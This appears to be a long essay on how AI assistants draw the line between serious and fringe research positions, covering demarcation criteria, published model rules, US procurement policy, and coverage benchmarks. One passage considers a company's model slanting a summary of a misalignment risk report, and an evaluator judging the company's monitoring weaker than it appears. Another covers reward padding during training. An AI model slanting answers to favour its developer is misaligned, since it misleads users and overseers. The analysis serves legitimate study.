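Working scientists usually decide whether to take a dissenting paper seriously without going through a list of conditions. In February 2016 physicists announced the first detection of gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime. Within days, critics had posted objections, including two full papers on viXra, a preprint server for alternative physics. Most physicists ignored them. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, attribute this to tacit knowledge that scientists acquire by belonging to a specialist community. Gravitational-wave scientists who were asked why they had ignored a different paper, which questioned the basis of their work, gave reasons that didn't require checking its equations. They said that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the author had achieved little in science, and that attacks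 on relativity were out of date. They also mentioned the paper's style.

Policy makers don't have this knowledge, so Collins and colleagues looked for differences that an outsider could recognize. They avoid judging who is rational or right. In their account, mainstream science maintains a tension between group authority and individual originality. Fringe science departs from it in one or more of six ways.

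| Sign of fringe science | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oblique orientation | It is aimed at the public, not at other scientists | Astrology |
| Norm violation | It breaks the basic norms of scientific conduct | Research that tobacco companies bought to create doubt |
| Revolutionary intent | It sets out to change the nature of science, not just a theory | Creationism |
| Primarily oppositional | Its main purpose is to attack an established theory | Anti-relativity groups |
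| Pathological individualism | It gives no weight to the judgment of the community | Letters announcing a private theory of the universe |
| Past its sell-by date | Scientists once debated it and have lost interest | Parapsychology |

Qualifications are not among the criteria because people with advanced degrees also hold fringe positions. At the 2014 conference of the Natural Philosophy Alliance, a fringe physics group, at least nine of the 23 listed presenters had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject. One argued for an expanding Earth and another for an electric universe, and they shared little beyond their opposition to mainstream physics.

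If insiders decide what is fringe, a field can keep its mistakes by not reading its critics. Collins and colleagues describe a "marshy ground" between mainstream and fringe where this has happened. For long periods physicists didn't consider the foundations of quantum theory a respectable subject, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. Research from this area later proved valuable for quantum computing and cryptography. The sell-by date is the sign most open to abuse, since supporters of a neglected idea can often say truthfully that nobody has refuted it.

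One reply is that ignoring the fringe is usually correct. *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, a 2022 essay on cold fusion, notes that many shunned scientists were later vindicated, but that far more fringe proposals were not. This is a good reason to skip a random paper on viXra, but it hardly supports ignoring a view that 12% of specialists hold.

A better reply is that applying the six signs can lead to a different judgment from the one insiders reach. Collins and colleagues count quantum foundations as mainstream by their criteria, even though a major preprint server has turned away some of the people who work on it. Wegener, whom geologists were wrong to ignore, would probably pass too, because he was trying to persuade them with geological evidence. But Collins and colleagues say that extending their analysis to the marshy ground will be harder, and many of the difficult cases on an open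 research question will be there.

### Chronic Lyme disease

Ticks spread Lyme disease, a bacterial infection. Medical guidelines recommend 10 to 28 days of antibiotics, and major medical organizations hold that relatively few patients have symptoms afterwards. Some doctors, researchers and patients disagree. They estimate that perhaps 10 to 20% of patients have lasting symptoms, suspect the infection can persist, and say much longer courses of antibiotics sometimes help.

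Elliott's *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* examines the claim that long-term antibiotics help patients. Most experts read several randomized trials as showing no benefit, and the treatment can have serious side effects, especially when given intravenously. The dissenters answer that some trials found improvements, for example in fatigue. They also say that the trials were too small, that some participants had already taken a lot of antibiotics, and that each trial tested a single drug, while doctors who use this treatment often combine several. They also cite case reports of dramatic recoveries. Prominent experts have called the dissent "antiscientific, baseless and unethical".

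Elliott doesn't run the dispute through all the tests, but the facts he gives are enough to try.

| Test | Is the dissent reasonable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Burdens of judgment | Yes | The evidence is complicated, and people weigh the risks differently |
| Norms for a critical community | Mostly yes | The dissenters publish, and they criticize the trials on statistical grounds that their opponents recognize |
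| Legitimacy, fairness and thresholds | Disputed | Case reports are weak evidence, but the complaints about the trials are of an ordinary kind |
| Fair hearing, forum and audience | It depends | A review for researchers and a page for patients call for different treatment |
| Insiders' judgment | No | Leading experts dismiss it |
| Six signs of fringe science | Mostly yes | The dissenting researchers want to change one treatment, not the nature of medicine |

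Elliott supposes that the experts who condemn the dissent would rule it out by criteria like Miller's, but thinks that others could reasonably disagree. Fairness is hard to apply because each side believes that the other is exposing patients to unnecessary harm. Legitimacy is also hard to apply. A state attorney general forced the Infectious Diseases Society of America to review its Lyme guidelines, which one side sees as political interference and the other as the correction of a flawed process. If doctors who prescribe long courses of antibiotics risk their licenses, as the dissenters say, then the mainstream is the side that falls short of Longino's norm of equality.

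Much of the disagreement between the tests disappears once we specify what the position must be reasonable for. Elliott distinguishes believing a claim from acting on it and from thinking it worth investigating. A researcher could disbelieve the dissenters and want the guidelines to ignore them, yet still favor another trial. A doctor who shares that disbelief might still discuss long-term antibiotics with a patient who is suffering badly and has tried everything else. "Worth investigating" seems the right standard for a window of research positions, and the Lyme dissent meets it. An assistant advising a patient needs a higher standard. Elliott warns that mentioning a dissenting view can make it look more plausible than it is, and cites the US National Institutes of Health website as an example of how to limit this. The site reported that multiple trials had shown no benefit, and added that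 some people had challenged that interpretation.

### What an AI system could check from text

An AI system with access to the published literature could apply parts of several tests. It could check whether a position has appeared in journals, whether its defenders have answered the main criticisms, and whether a study was large enough to detect the effect its authors say is absent. It could make this last check for the Lyme trials. It could also recognize some signs of fringe science, because groups such as the Natural Philosophy Alliance announce their opposition to mainstream physics on their own websites.

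Evidential thresholds are harder to check than they look. A report of the second ladybug experiment, with seven days of data, would seem unremarkable to a reader who didn't know what happened on the eighth day of the first experiment. Motive and political legitimacy depend on who paid for the research and who lobbied for it. A system that can search the web may find funding disclosures and court records, but not what nobody wrote down, such as a doctor's decision to keep quiet for fear of a licensing board. To assess fairness, a system could work out who would bear the harm if a view were wrong, but Miller regards the just distribution of that harm as a matter for public debate.

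Community standing is probably the hardest thing to judge from text. Collins and colleagues say that nearly all the papers arXiv rejects look and read like ordinary scientific papers. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) points out that physicists learn what to ignore largely through years of face-to-face contact, which language models don't have. A model could use citations and publication records as a substitute, but in 1925 a count of geologists' endorsements would have gone against Wegener.

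## Who draws the line in practice, and who should?

Nobody reviews an assistant's answer about method M before the researcher reads it, so in practice the model itself usually decides which positions count as reasonable. But its developer trained it to follow certain rules, governments want to influence those rules, and specialists and editors wrote much of the text it learned from. Any of these parties, or the user, might claim the right to make that decision.

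| Who decides | Standard | Who appoints them | How to challenge a decision | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its own published rules | Nobody outside the company | Send feedback, or use another product | Sales, reputation, relations with governments |
| Government, as a buyer | Terms in purchase contracts | Voters, indirectly | Mostly through politics | Support for its own policies |
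| Wikipedia's editors | Prominence in reliable sources | Volunteers appoint themselves | Open discussion among editors | Usually no money, but often strong opinions |
| Panel of specialists | Their reading of the evidence | Whoever convenes the panel | Publish criticism, or convene another panel | Careers, grants and past positions |
| User | Whatever serves the user's purpose | Nobody | No outside check | Often wants a particular answer |
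| The model | What it learned in training | Its developer | Ask again, or ask another model | None of its own that anyone has established, but training may favor its developer |

### Rules that developers publish

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates factual questions from moral ones. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should rely on evidence and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. It should generally answer a question about whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. It should still say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, it should give the strongest arguments for each significant view and divide attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

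That last rule fits method M best. It is Overton pluralism with unequal space for different views, which reduces the risk of false balance. But acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they did for Wegener's theory of continental drift in 1925, and the rule doesn't specify which should take priority. It also leaves the model to decide whether a view held by 3 specialists out of 100 is "significant".

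Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the state of the evidence. Claude should be reticent where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The evidence on method M would count as ambiguous. For politics, Anthropic also wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (Fortune, 2025). That may be a good rule for two political parties, but it should not be applied to research unchanged, because on method M it would give position D as much room as position A.

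Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company can propose changes. Legal, communications and global affairs staff give input alongside researchers, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to maintain "OpenAI's license to operate". A company can reasonably want that, but it gives OpenAI an interest in how some questions are answered, above all whether its own products are safe.

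Publishing the rules provides some protection, because an outsider can compare an answer with the rule and complain. OpenAI also asks the public what the rules should be. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and made some changes where they didn't. This is a sensible way to find out how people want an assistant to handle disagreement, but it doesn't help decide whether position D deserves a paragraph, since hardly any of those people will have heard of the methods in question.

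Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation.

OpenAI's rules allow some deliberate departures from objectivity, because objectivity is a default that users and companies building on its models can override. In OpenAI's example, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the person using the product may not know about the instruction. A firm that sells method M could similarly build a research assistant that argues for A. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of deception. OpenAI has also promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own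 products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise wouldn't cover the firm's assistant.

### Governments as customers

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells US agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

1. Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".
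2. Ideological neutrality: models must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The first principle suits open research questions well. An assistant that stated as a fact that method M will work would violate it.

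The second is harder to apply because the order takes a position on what counts as ideology. Its description of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it says DEI displaces the commitment to truth. But psychologists study unconscious bias and disagree about how well the usual tests for it predict behavior. The order doesn't forbid a model from describing that debate, but a cautious vendor might still leave out one side, since an omission is less likely to lose it a contract than a paragraph an official dislikes. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) argues more broadly that the order's definition of political bias points towards supporting the government's position on contentious issues.

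The guidance now in force is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to add the principles to their procurement policies and create a way for their staff to report outputs that violate them. It lapses after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy, which funds much scientific research, put the memorandum into effect with a letter of the same title that sets mandatory procedures for the whole department.

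The requirements are milder than the order's title suggests. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited. The guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. It exempts national security systems managed by the Department of Defense, models under free open-source licenses, and models that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration. Under the Federal Register text, a vendor can meet the neutrality principle's requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt and evaluations. A vendor that breaks its contract gets a reasonable time to fix the problem, and pays for the model's removal if the agency then cancels.

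The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so if an agency's assistant leaves out a university researcher's position, the researcher can't use the order to sue. The reporting process is for people who work at the agency.

The order may also affect people who never use a government assistant, because a company may not want to maintain separate models for agencies and everyone else. Fortune noted that Anthropic publicized its political neutrality while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't show the campaign caused Anthropic's work, but developers clearly have a reason to care what a large customer thinks of their Overton windows.

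### Wikipedia's rule on due weight

Wikipedia's editors have had to settle this question for thousands of topics. Under their neutrality policy, an article should represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, and give each one space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or with editors doesn't count.

The policy's rule of thumb is that if most people in a field hold a view, an editor should easily find standard reference works that support it, and if a significant minority holds it, an editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. A view held by only a tiny minority doesn't belong in the article, even if the editor can prove it, but it may get its own article. An editor who objects can argue the point on the article's discussion page and then ask a wider group of editors to join in.

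The rule handles Wegener's case better than one might expect. An encyclopedia that followed it in 1925 would have named him, described his theory briefly and reported that most geologists rejected it, which would have been a good summary of the field at the time. The rule does worse when evidence arrives suddenly. When the first proofs against the exponential time hypothesis appeared in October 2026, almost every textbook and survey article still treated the hypothesis as a standard assumption. That delay is acceptable for an encyclopedia, but not for a researcher planning next month's work.

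The rule works for volunteers because they only have to judge which sources are reliable and count what those sources contain, without judging the evidence themselves. OpenAI's rule on dividing attention looks similar, but it also depends on evidential support, which an assistant can't measure by counting sources.

### Specialists and users

A panel of specialists can judge the evidence and read a new result on the day it appears, but panels are small and can leave out minority positions. If someone drew nine people at random from the 100 specialists on method M, there would be a 30% chance that none of them held position C and a 75% chance that none held D. Panelists can recognize a position as reasonable without holding it, particularly if their task is to list what is worth investigating rather than to vote on what is true. But the 12 specialists who expect method M to fail would probably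 rather not rely on the other 88 to include their position.

A report that every member signs can also hide disagreement. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, draws on work by Alfred Moore to explain why. Dissenters who remain unconvinced sometimes accept a consensus for practical reasons, because they think their objections got a fair hearing. A panel that draws an Overton window should therefore publish minority opinions.

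Whoever convenes the panel has a lot of power over the result, as does whoever chooses the experts for a survey. The inventors of M would pick different people than its critics would. Challenging a panel can be slow and bitter. In the Lyme disease dispute, it took a state attorney general to force a review of the guidelines.

Only users know what they need the answer for. A researcher looking for a neglected project wants a wide window, while a hospital manager who has to choose a system this week wants a narrower one. It makes sense for users to set the width, and OpenAI lets them request arguments from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

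Letting users decide what the window contains makes less sense, because nobody can ask for a position they have never heard of. Users also have favorites, and a researcher who has spent three years on method M may phrase the question so that A seems the natural answer. Under the Model Spec, the facts in a response shouldn't change with the phrasing of an objective question, and the assistant shouldn't change its stance just to agree with the user. OpenAI adds that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to request it explicitly, so that the change is visible.

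### Leaving it to the model

The model can read far more papers than a panel can, it answers immediately, and it doesn't have to agree on a report with colleagues, but its judgment may not be good enough. One way to test this would be to give several models pairs of research proposals, ask which proposal in each pair is better, and compare their choices with specialists' labels. Suppose that on 92 pairs, the best model's choices match the labels 60% of the time and a typical specialist's match them 77% of the time.

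Guessing would get 50% right on average, or 46 of the 92 pairs, and 60% is about 55 pairs. If the model had one try at each pair, guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. This is also the best score from several models, which makes it more likely that a score this high came from chance. So the result would be only weak evidence that the model had any research taste.

Such a result would be a good reason not to substitute the model's ranking of research ideas for the specialists'. It wouldn't show that the model draws bad windows, because choosing the better of two proposals is different from recognizing that both are serious. Choosing may also be harder, since two good proposals can differ only slightly, and even the specialist in the example disagrees with almost a quarter of the labels. But if a model has to keep its list short, it has to rank ideas to decide what to cut.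 Unless it has done well on a test of this kind, it would be safer for it to gather candidates from the literature and leave the cutting to people.

### When the developer is a party to the dispute

The hardest case for a developer's own rules is a disagreement about the developer. For example, a company might report that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). An outside evaluator might then publish a review of the report.

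The evaluator's best guess is that the company is right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It thinks the report's evidence is too thin to rule out misalignment, and it isn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It has also seen examples missing from the public version that lead it to think the company's monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests.

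A researcher might ask the company's own model what the positions on this question are. The model could reply that the company rated the risk as low and that an outside evaluator reviewed the claim and agreed. Both statements would be true, but they would mislead the researcher because they leave out why the risk is low. If it is low because the models can't yet do much damage, it will rise as they improve, whereas working safeguards might keep it low for longer.

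Scores for Overton pluralism could easily fail to reflect this omission. Scorers who sort positions only by verdict would find one here, "the risk is low", and give the reply full marks for coverage. If they also sorted by reason, they would find at least two, only one of which is in the reply. The reply could also have mentioned a third possibility, that the risk is higher than either organization thinks and the evaluator's methods missed it.

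The company trains the model, writes the rules on balance and benefits if readers are reassured, so even if the model doesn't slant its reply, a researcher has no easy way to tell an innocent omission from one that serves the company. OpenAI's rules address part of this problem. In one example, if a user asks for a critique of the company's decision not to release all its models openly, the assistant should write it. But a researcher who has never heard of the evaluator's objections won't know to ask for them.

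Asking another company's model helps with some biases, because a competitor has no reason to protect the company that wrote the report. But both companies benefit if the public believes that developers' risk reports are generally sound, and a second opinion from a rival doesn't remove that bias. The evaluator is a better source on this question than either company, though it too needed the reporting company's cooperation to see the unpublished examples. A model that has read only the public documents can't judge those examples, but it can report that the evaluator saw more than the public did and became more worried about the monitoring.

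Axios describes how Anthropic tested for political bias with pairs of prompts, one from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning one, and graded the responses for evenhandedness. An outside group could use a similar method to test whether Claude favors particular developers. It could write a fictional risk report and a critical review of it, since a model might recognize real documents. It could then have Claude summarize the pair twice, once with Anthropic's name on the report and once with OpenAI's, and compare how much of the criticism each summary includes.

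### One standard or several intermediaries

Every assistant could follow a single standard for where to draw the line, perhaps maintained by an expert body. Alternatively, several intermediaries (people and organizations that pass on experts' findings) could each draw their own Overton window and criticize one another's.

The main argument for a single standard is accountability. Critics have one text to examine, and when they find a mistake, it can be corrected for everyone at once. OpenAI compares its own rules to a constitution and case law, and argues that publishing rules forces any change to be explicit and helps people coordinate even when they disagree. A single standard also requires less work from experts, who are scarce. If only a few dozen people understand honesty training well, they may have time to draw up one good list of positions, but not ten.

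*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against a central standard, mainly on the grounds that justifying one is circular. We need to know that a process is reliable to know that the positions it excludes are really bad, but we can't know that it is reliable without already knowing that those positions are really bad. The paper argues that following expert consensus doesn't avoid this problem, because someone must first choose which consensuses to follow, and that is not much easier than finding the truth.

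A defender of central standards could reply that we can test the process on old questions whose answers we now know, for example by checking whether it would have included continental drift in 1925, given only what geologists had published by then. This test is useful but limited. The paper discusses Peter Vickers's list of 30 scientific facts that he expects to last, such as that the Sun is a star, and suggests that experts reach lasting answers mainly on the easier questions. A process that does well on those questions might still do badly on the ones that remain open.

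The benefit of having several intermediaries is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a field relies on one assistant, and there is a 20% chance that it wrongly leaves out position C. Then there is a 20% chance that nobody hears about C from an assistant. Now suppose that the field divides equally among five assistants, each with the same 20% chance of leaving C out, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all five leave it out is

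0.2^5 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. The average researcher is still 20% likely to miss C. But almost always, some researchers will have heard of it, and they can tell the others.

The same arithmetic applies to bad positions. If each assistant has a 20% chance of including position E, the groundless claim that models above a certain size cannot lie, the chance that at least one of the five includes it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. This also assumes that the assistants err independently, which is a strong assumption. If they all learned from the same papers, and in 15% of cases this makes them all miss C, five assistants are hardly better than one.

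The paper describes the "symmetry problem" as the main difficulty for its view. Bad intermediaries can imitate whatever good ones do to earn trust. For example, the seller of method M could sponsor a newsletter with the same sober tone and long reference lists as an independent one. The paper concedes that there is usually no neutral way to tell the two apart, but argues that pretending to have one is worse, because it places a fallible authority beyond criticism.

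This reply is weaker for the citizens and vaccines that the paper discusses than for a research field. Researchers can often read the data, repeat the experiment and publish a rebuttal of the newsletter, whereas a parent can't rerun a vaccine trial. Including a bad position is therefore usually only a nuisance to researchers, while omitting a good one can set them back years. That favors several intermediaries for research questions and a more central standard for advice to patients and the public. A common rule would still be useful in research if it covered only procedure and didn't require agreement on the positions themselves. For instance, it could require every developer to disclose how its assistant selects positions and who has paid to change the selection, which is close to what vendors are already asked to do under the US guidance.

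However, five chatbots are not necessarily five intermediaries in the paper's sense. The paper mainly defends human intermediaries and argues that AI should be one fallible source among many. In a research field, these intermediaries are the people who write review articles, the people who organize workshops, and the supervisors who tell a student that a famous result is shakier than it looks. If researchers stop consulting them because an assistant is quicker, the competition will be mostly between a few companies whose models draw on the same papers.

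## Do current models cover the serious positions and leave out the fringe ones?

Researchers have mostly tested coverage on questions about values and politics, and validity on settled science. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how a model would handle an open research question such as the one about method M.

### Coverage on values and politics

The most careful measurement of coverage so far is probably OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view, rated eight models' responses from 1 to 5 for how well they represented that view, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

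An algorithm identified viewpoints from the votes by grouping people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, so nobody had to list the possible opinions in advance. The groups seem to reflect real differences, because people approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. A response covers a viewpoint if people in that group rate it at least 4 on average ("mostly represented").

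On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints. The typical question had nearly eight viewpoints, so a response usually satisfied about three of the groups that held them. DeepSeek V3 had the highest overall score, but OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions and second to last on the other 45.

Pooling the models helped less than one might hope. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight responses covers it, the score rises to 0.687. Eight models that each covered 39% of viewpoints independently would together cover 1 − 0.61^8, or about 98%. So the models mostly missed the same viewpoints, which is bad news for the idea that several assistants would make up for one another's omissions. (Some groups may also be hard for any response to satisfy.)

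A view counts as covered only if the people who hold it feel represented, so a low score doesn't mean that the responses never mentioned it. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints, but it's hard to believe that they said nothing about either side. On climate policy, about 80% of participants belonged to one group, and only o4-mini's response made that group feel represented.

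Full coverage may not be a sensible target either. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm allowed groups of one. Only one person seems to have held one of the four viewpoints on diversity programs. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by the number of people who held them, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.48, still below the 0.524 that a response would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question.

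All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. To test three newer ones, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated the new models' responses to the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. Newer models therefore didn't reliably cover more positions, at least up to late 2025.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with results from an earlier study of how politically slanted people think models are. Models with higher coverage tended to look less neutral (r = −0.41). One explanation is that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think. But the comparison includes only seven models and 15 questions. With seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, more than a third of the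 time.

OvertonBench doesn't measure coverage of research positions and wasn't designed to. Its questions were chosen so that members of the public could answer them without specialist knowledge, such as whether working hard is the best way to succeed. A few do have factual answers, such as whether there are aliens and whether social media harms young people. Researchers actively study the social media question, but the benchmark's viewpoints on it came from a sample of the public, so a response could satisfy every group and still omit the main positions in the research literature.

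Other coverage benchmarks have the same limitation, including two described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), one that uses crowd discussions and another that uses book reviews. A single comparison in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) provides a little evidence from academic literature itself. One AI-assisted review looked "bland and mainstream" beside a second review that drew on papers from outside the Western research mainstream. The first review listed as a gap in knowledge something that the second showed researchers had already explored at length. A researcher who relied on the first review could waste time repeating that work.

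### How training changes coverage

Post-training had already moved some models towards giving several views at once by 2024. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compared how Llama 2 answered 434 contested yes-or-no questions before and after post-training. GPT-4 classified five sampled answers per question from each version as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Before post-training, most answers took one side, and the side often changed between samples. Afterwards, answers were about eleven times as long, far more of them presented both sides, and the five samples resembled each other more.

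This study is now mainly of historical interest because it used Llama 2, a 2023 model. Its measure also has a weakness for research, because it counts "both" as the pluralistic answer, which makes sense only if both sides are reasonable. That wasn't true of all 434 questions, one of which was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

More recently, researchers have trained models for coverage directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It works as follows:

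1. The researchers start with thousands of social situations, each with a reference list of at least five distinct perspectives. Language models wrote the perspectives, and people reviewed the original set.
2. They train a small model to recognize when two sentences express the same perspective.
3. The model in training writes several responses to each situation. A program matches each perspective in a response to at most one on the reference list, so that a model can't get credit twice for the same idea.
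4. Each response gets up to 1.5 points for the share of the list it covers, up to 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for format. Training favors responses that score above the average for their group.

The table compares models the researchers trained with models they only prompted for several perspectives. The paper's own test scores each response out of 100 for how well it matches the reference perspectives. For the OvertonBench questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged coverage in place of human raters, so these scores aren't directly comparable with human ratings.

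| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, trained | OvertonBench questions, prompted | OvertonBench questions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | Not trained | 0.441 | Not trained |

Training improved Qwen3-8B by 73% on the paper's own test, but by only 27% on questions from an outside source, OvertonBench. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, did slightly better than the trained Qwen3-8B on the OvertonBench questions with only an instruction to give several perspectives.

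When the researchers removed the 0.3 points for distinctness, responses to the training prompts kept getting longer and the share of distinct perspectives fell from about 98% to about 90%, because the model had learned to raise its coverage by padding.

The reward doesn't penalize unreasonable perspectives as long as they're distinct. If this method were used on the question about method M, with positions A to D as the reference list, a response containing A and B would cover half the list. Adding the groundless position E would leave the response's coverage and distinctness unchanged, so the reward would be the same. This may do little harm on moral questions, but for research the reward would need a penalty for low validity.

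The other difficulty is that a model can't earn points for a position missing from the reference list. If a language model writes the list and leaves out position C, the model being trained gets no reward for including C.

### Validity on settled science

Settled questions are a simple test of validity because there is only one position to include. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether models switch to false balance when a user sounds doubtful. Cheon used 135,000 responses from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The user's tone ranged from neutral to strongly skeptical while the question stayed the same.

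None of the models switched to false balance with skeptical users. On climate change, Llama became more assertive, using phrases that affirm the consensus about three times as often with a strongly skeptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen became somewhat more assertive, and Mistral hardly changed.

Mistral may have kept its position mainly because the user's doubt barely affected its internal activity. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly skeptical. The best classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

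The results were less reassuring for vaccines and longer conversations. Llama rebutted a common vaccine myth less firmly when the user was skeptical than when the user was neutral, whereas it had rebutted climate myths more firmly for skeptical users. As a user grew more skeptical about climate change over five turns, Llama's overall assertiveness barely changed, because it corrected myths more strongly but stated basic facts more weakly. Cheon cautions that the multi-turn test used a modest number of items and that larger models may behave differently.

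A model can pass a test like this without much judgment about which positions are serious. A model that always gave the majority view would do perfectly on climate change but would leave out the view of the 12 specialists who expect method M to fail. Testing that judgment requires a question with several serious positions and some fringe ones, which the model has to tell apart.

### Chatbots that rely on fringe papers

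Collins and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone deliberately changes a chatbot's sources. They told one version of ChatGPT to rely on ten fringe physics papers about gravitational waves, and another to rely on ten about the fine structure constant, a number that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force and that no accepted theory explains. Two physicists scored the correctness of both versions' answers out of ten, along with answers from ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-5.1.

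On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. On the fine structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.8, while the fringe version mostly got zeros. For example, physicists don't know whether a deeper law explains the constant, but the fringe version generated the claim that one does, along with several incompatible derivations.

The fringe answers were fluent and detailed, and the authors who weren't physicists admitted they couldn't have distinguished them from the serious answers without help. This suggests that an ordinary user is unlikely to catch poor validity by reading an answer closely, particularly on a subject as technical as honesty training.

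ChatGPT used the fringe physics papers because the researchers told it to, so the result doesn't show that it tends to promote fringe physics. Without that instruction, it gave mainstream answers. Collins and colleagues think this happens because mainstream science makes up most of the technical writing online. If they are right, fringe answers should be more likely on topics with less technical writing online. They also asked several models to write up an invented discovery involving a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models flagged the error. None pointed out that the detector in the story couldn't have picked up the signal.

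Many open research questions have a small literature. A few dozen papers might discuss method M, so ten bad papers would make up a much larger share of a model's training data on M than of its training data on gravitational waves.

### Noticing that findings conflict

To identify the Overton window for a research question from the literature, a model first has to detect where papers disagree. This takes more than comparing their conclusions, since opposite results can both be right if the experiments used different doses or tissues.

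*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) turns this into a puzzle. Twelve laboratories repeat some of one another's experiments, but a copying error may have reversed all the results in a laboratory's records, so that increases look like decreases. If two laboratories report opposite results for the same experiment, exactly one of them should have reversed records. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are reversed. Each of the 48 puzzles has 24 clues. The best answer fits 23 of them, the runner-up fits 22, and no other answer fits more than 21.

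The researchers presented the same puzzles in several ways, including as plain logic and as scientific reports written so that the second-best answer fit a biologist's expectations better than the best one did. The table shows how often two models found the best answer.

| How the puzzle appeared | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logic | 90% | 96% |
| Reports, with expected biology favoring the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
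| Reports, with no such preference | 77% | 79% |
| Reports favoring the runner-up, plus a request to formalize the problem | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that the experiments came in pairs | 85% | 92% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both solve the logic. But when the expected biology favored the runner-up, Claude Opus 5 chose the runner-up 71% of the time, compared with 2% when it didn't. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be chance. Among four other models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 did worst, finding the best answer in none of the 48 puzzles when biology favored the runner-up.

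Zeevi and colleagues accept that scientists also rely on what they already believe and are often right to distrust one surprising result. They don't claim that following the clues is always better science. However, the instructions allowed for only one wrong relation, and the runner-up could be right only if two clues were wrong. The puzzles are also artificial, and a language model supplied the "expected" biology.

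This pull towards the expected answer is worrying for a window of research positions because the errors it causes aren't random. Minority positions usually depend on results that most people in the field didn't expect, so a model that tends to explain such results away will drop minority positions more often than popular ones.

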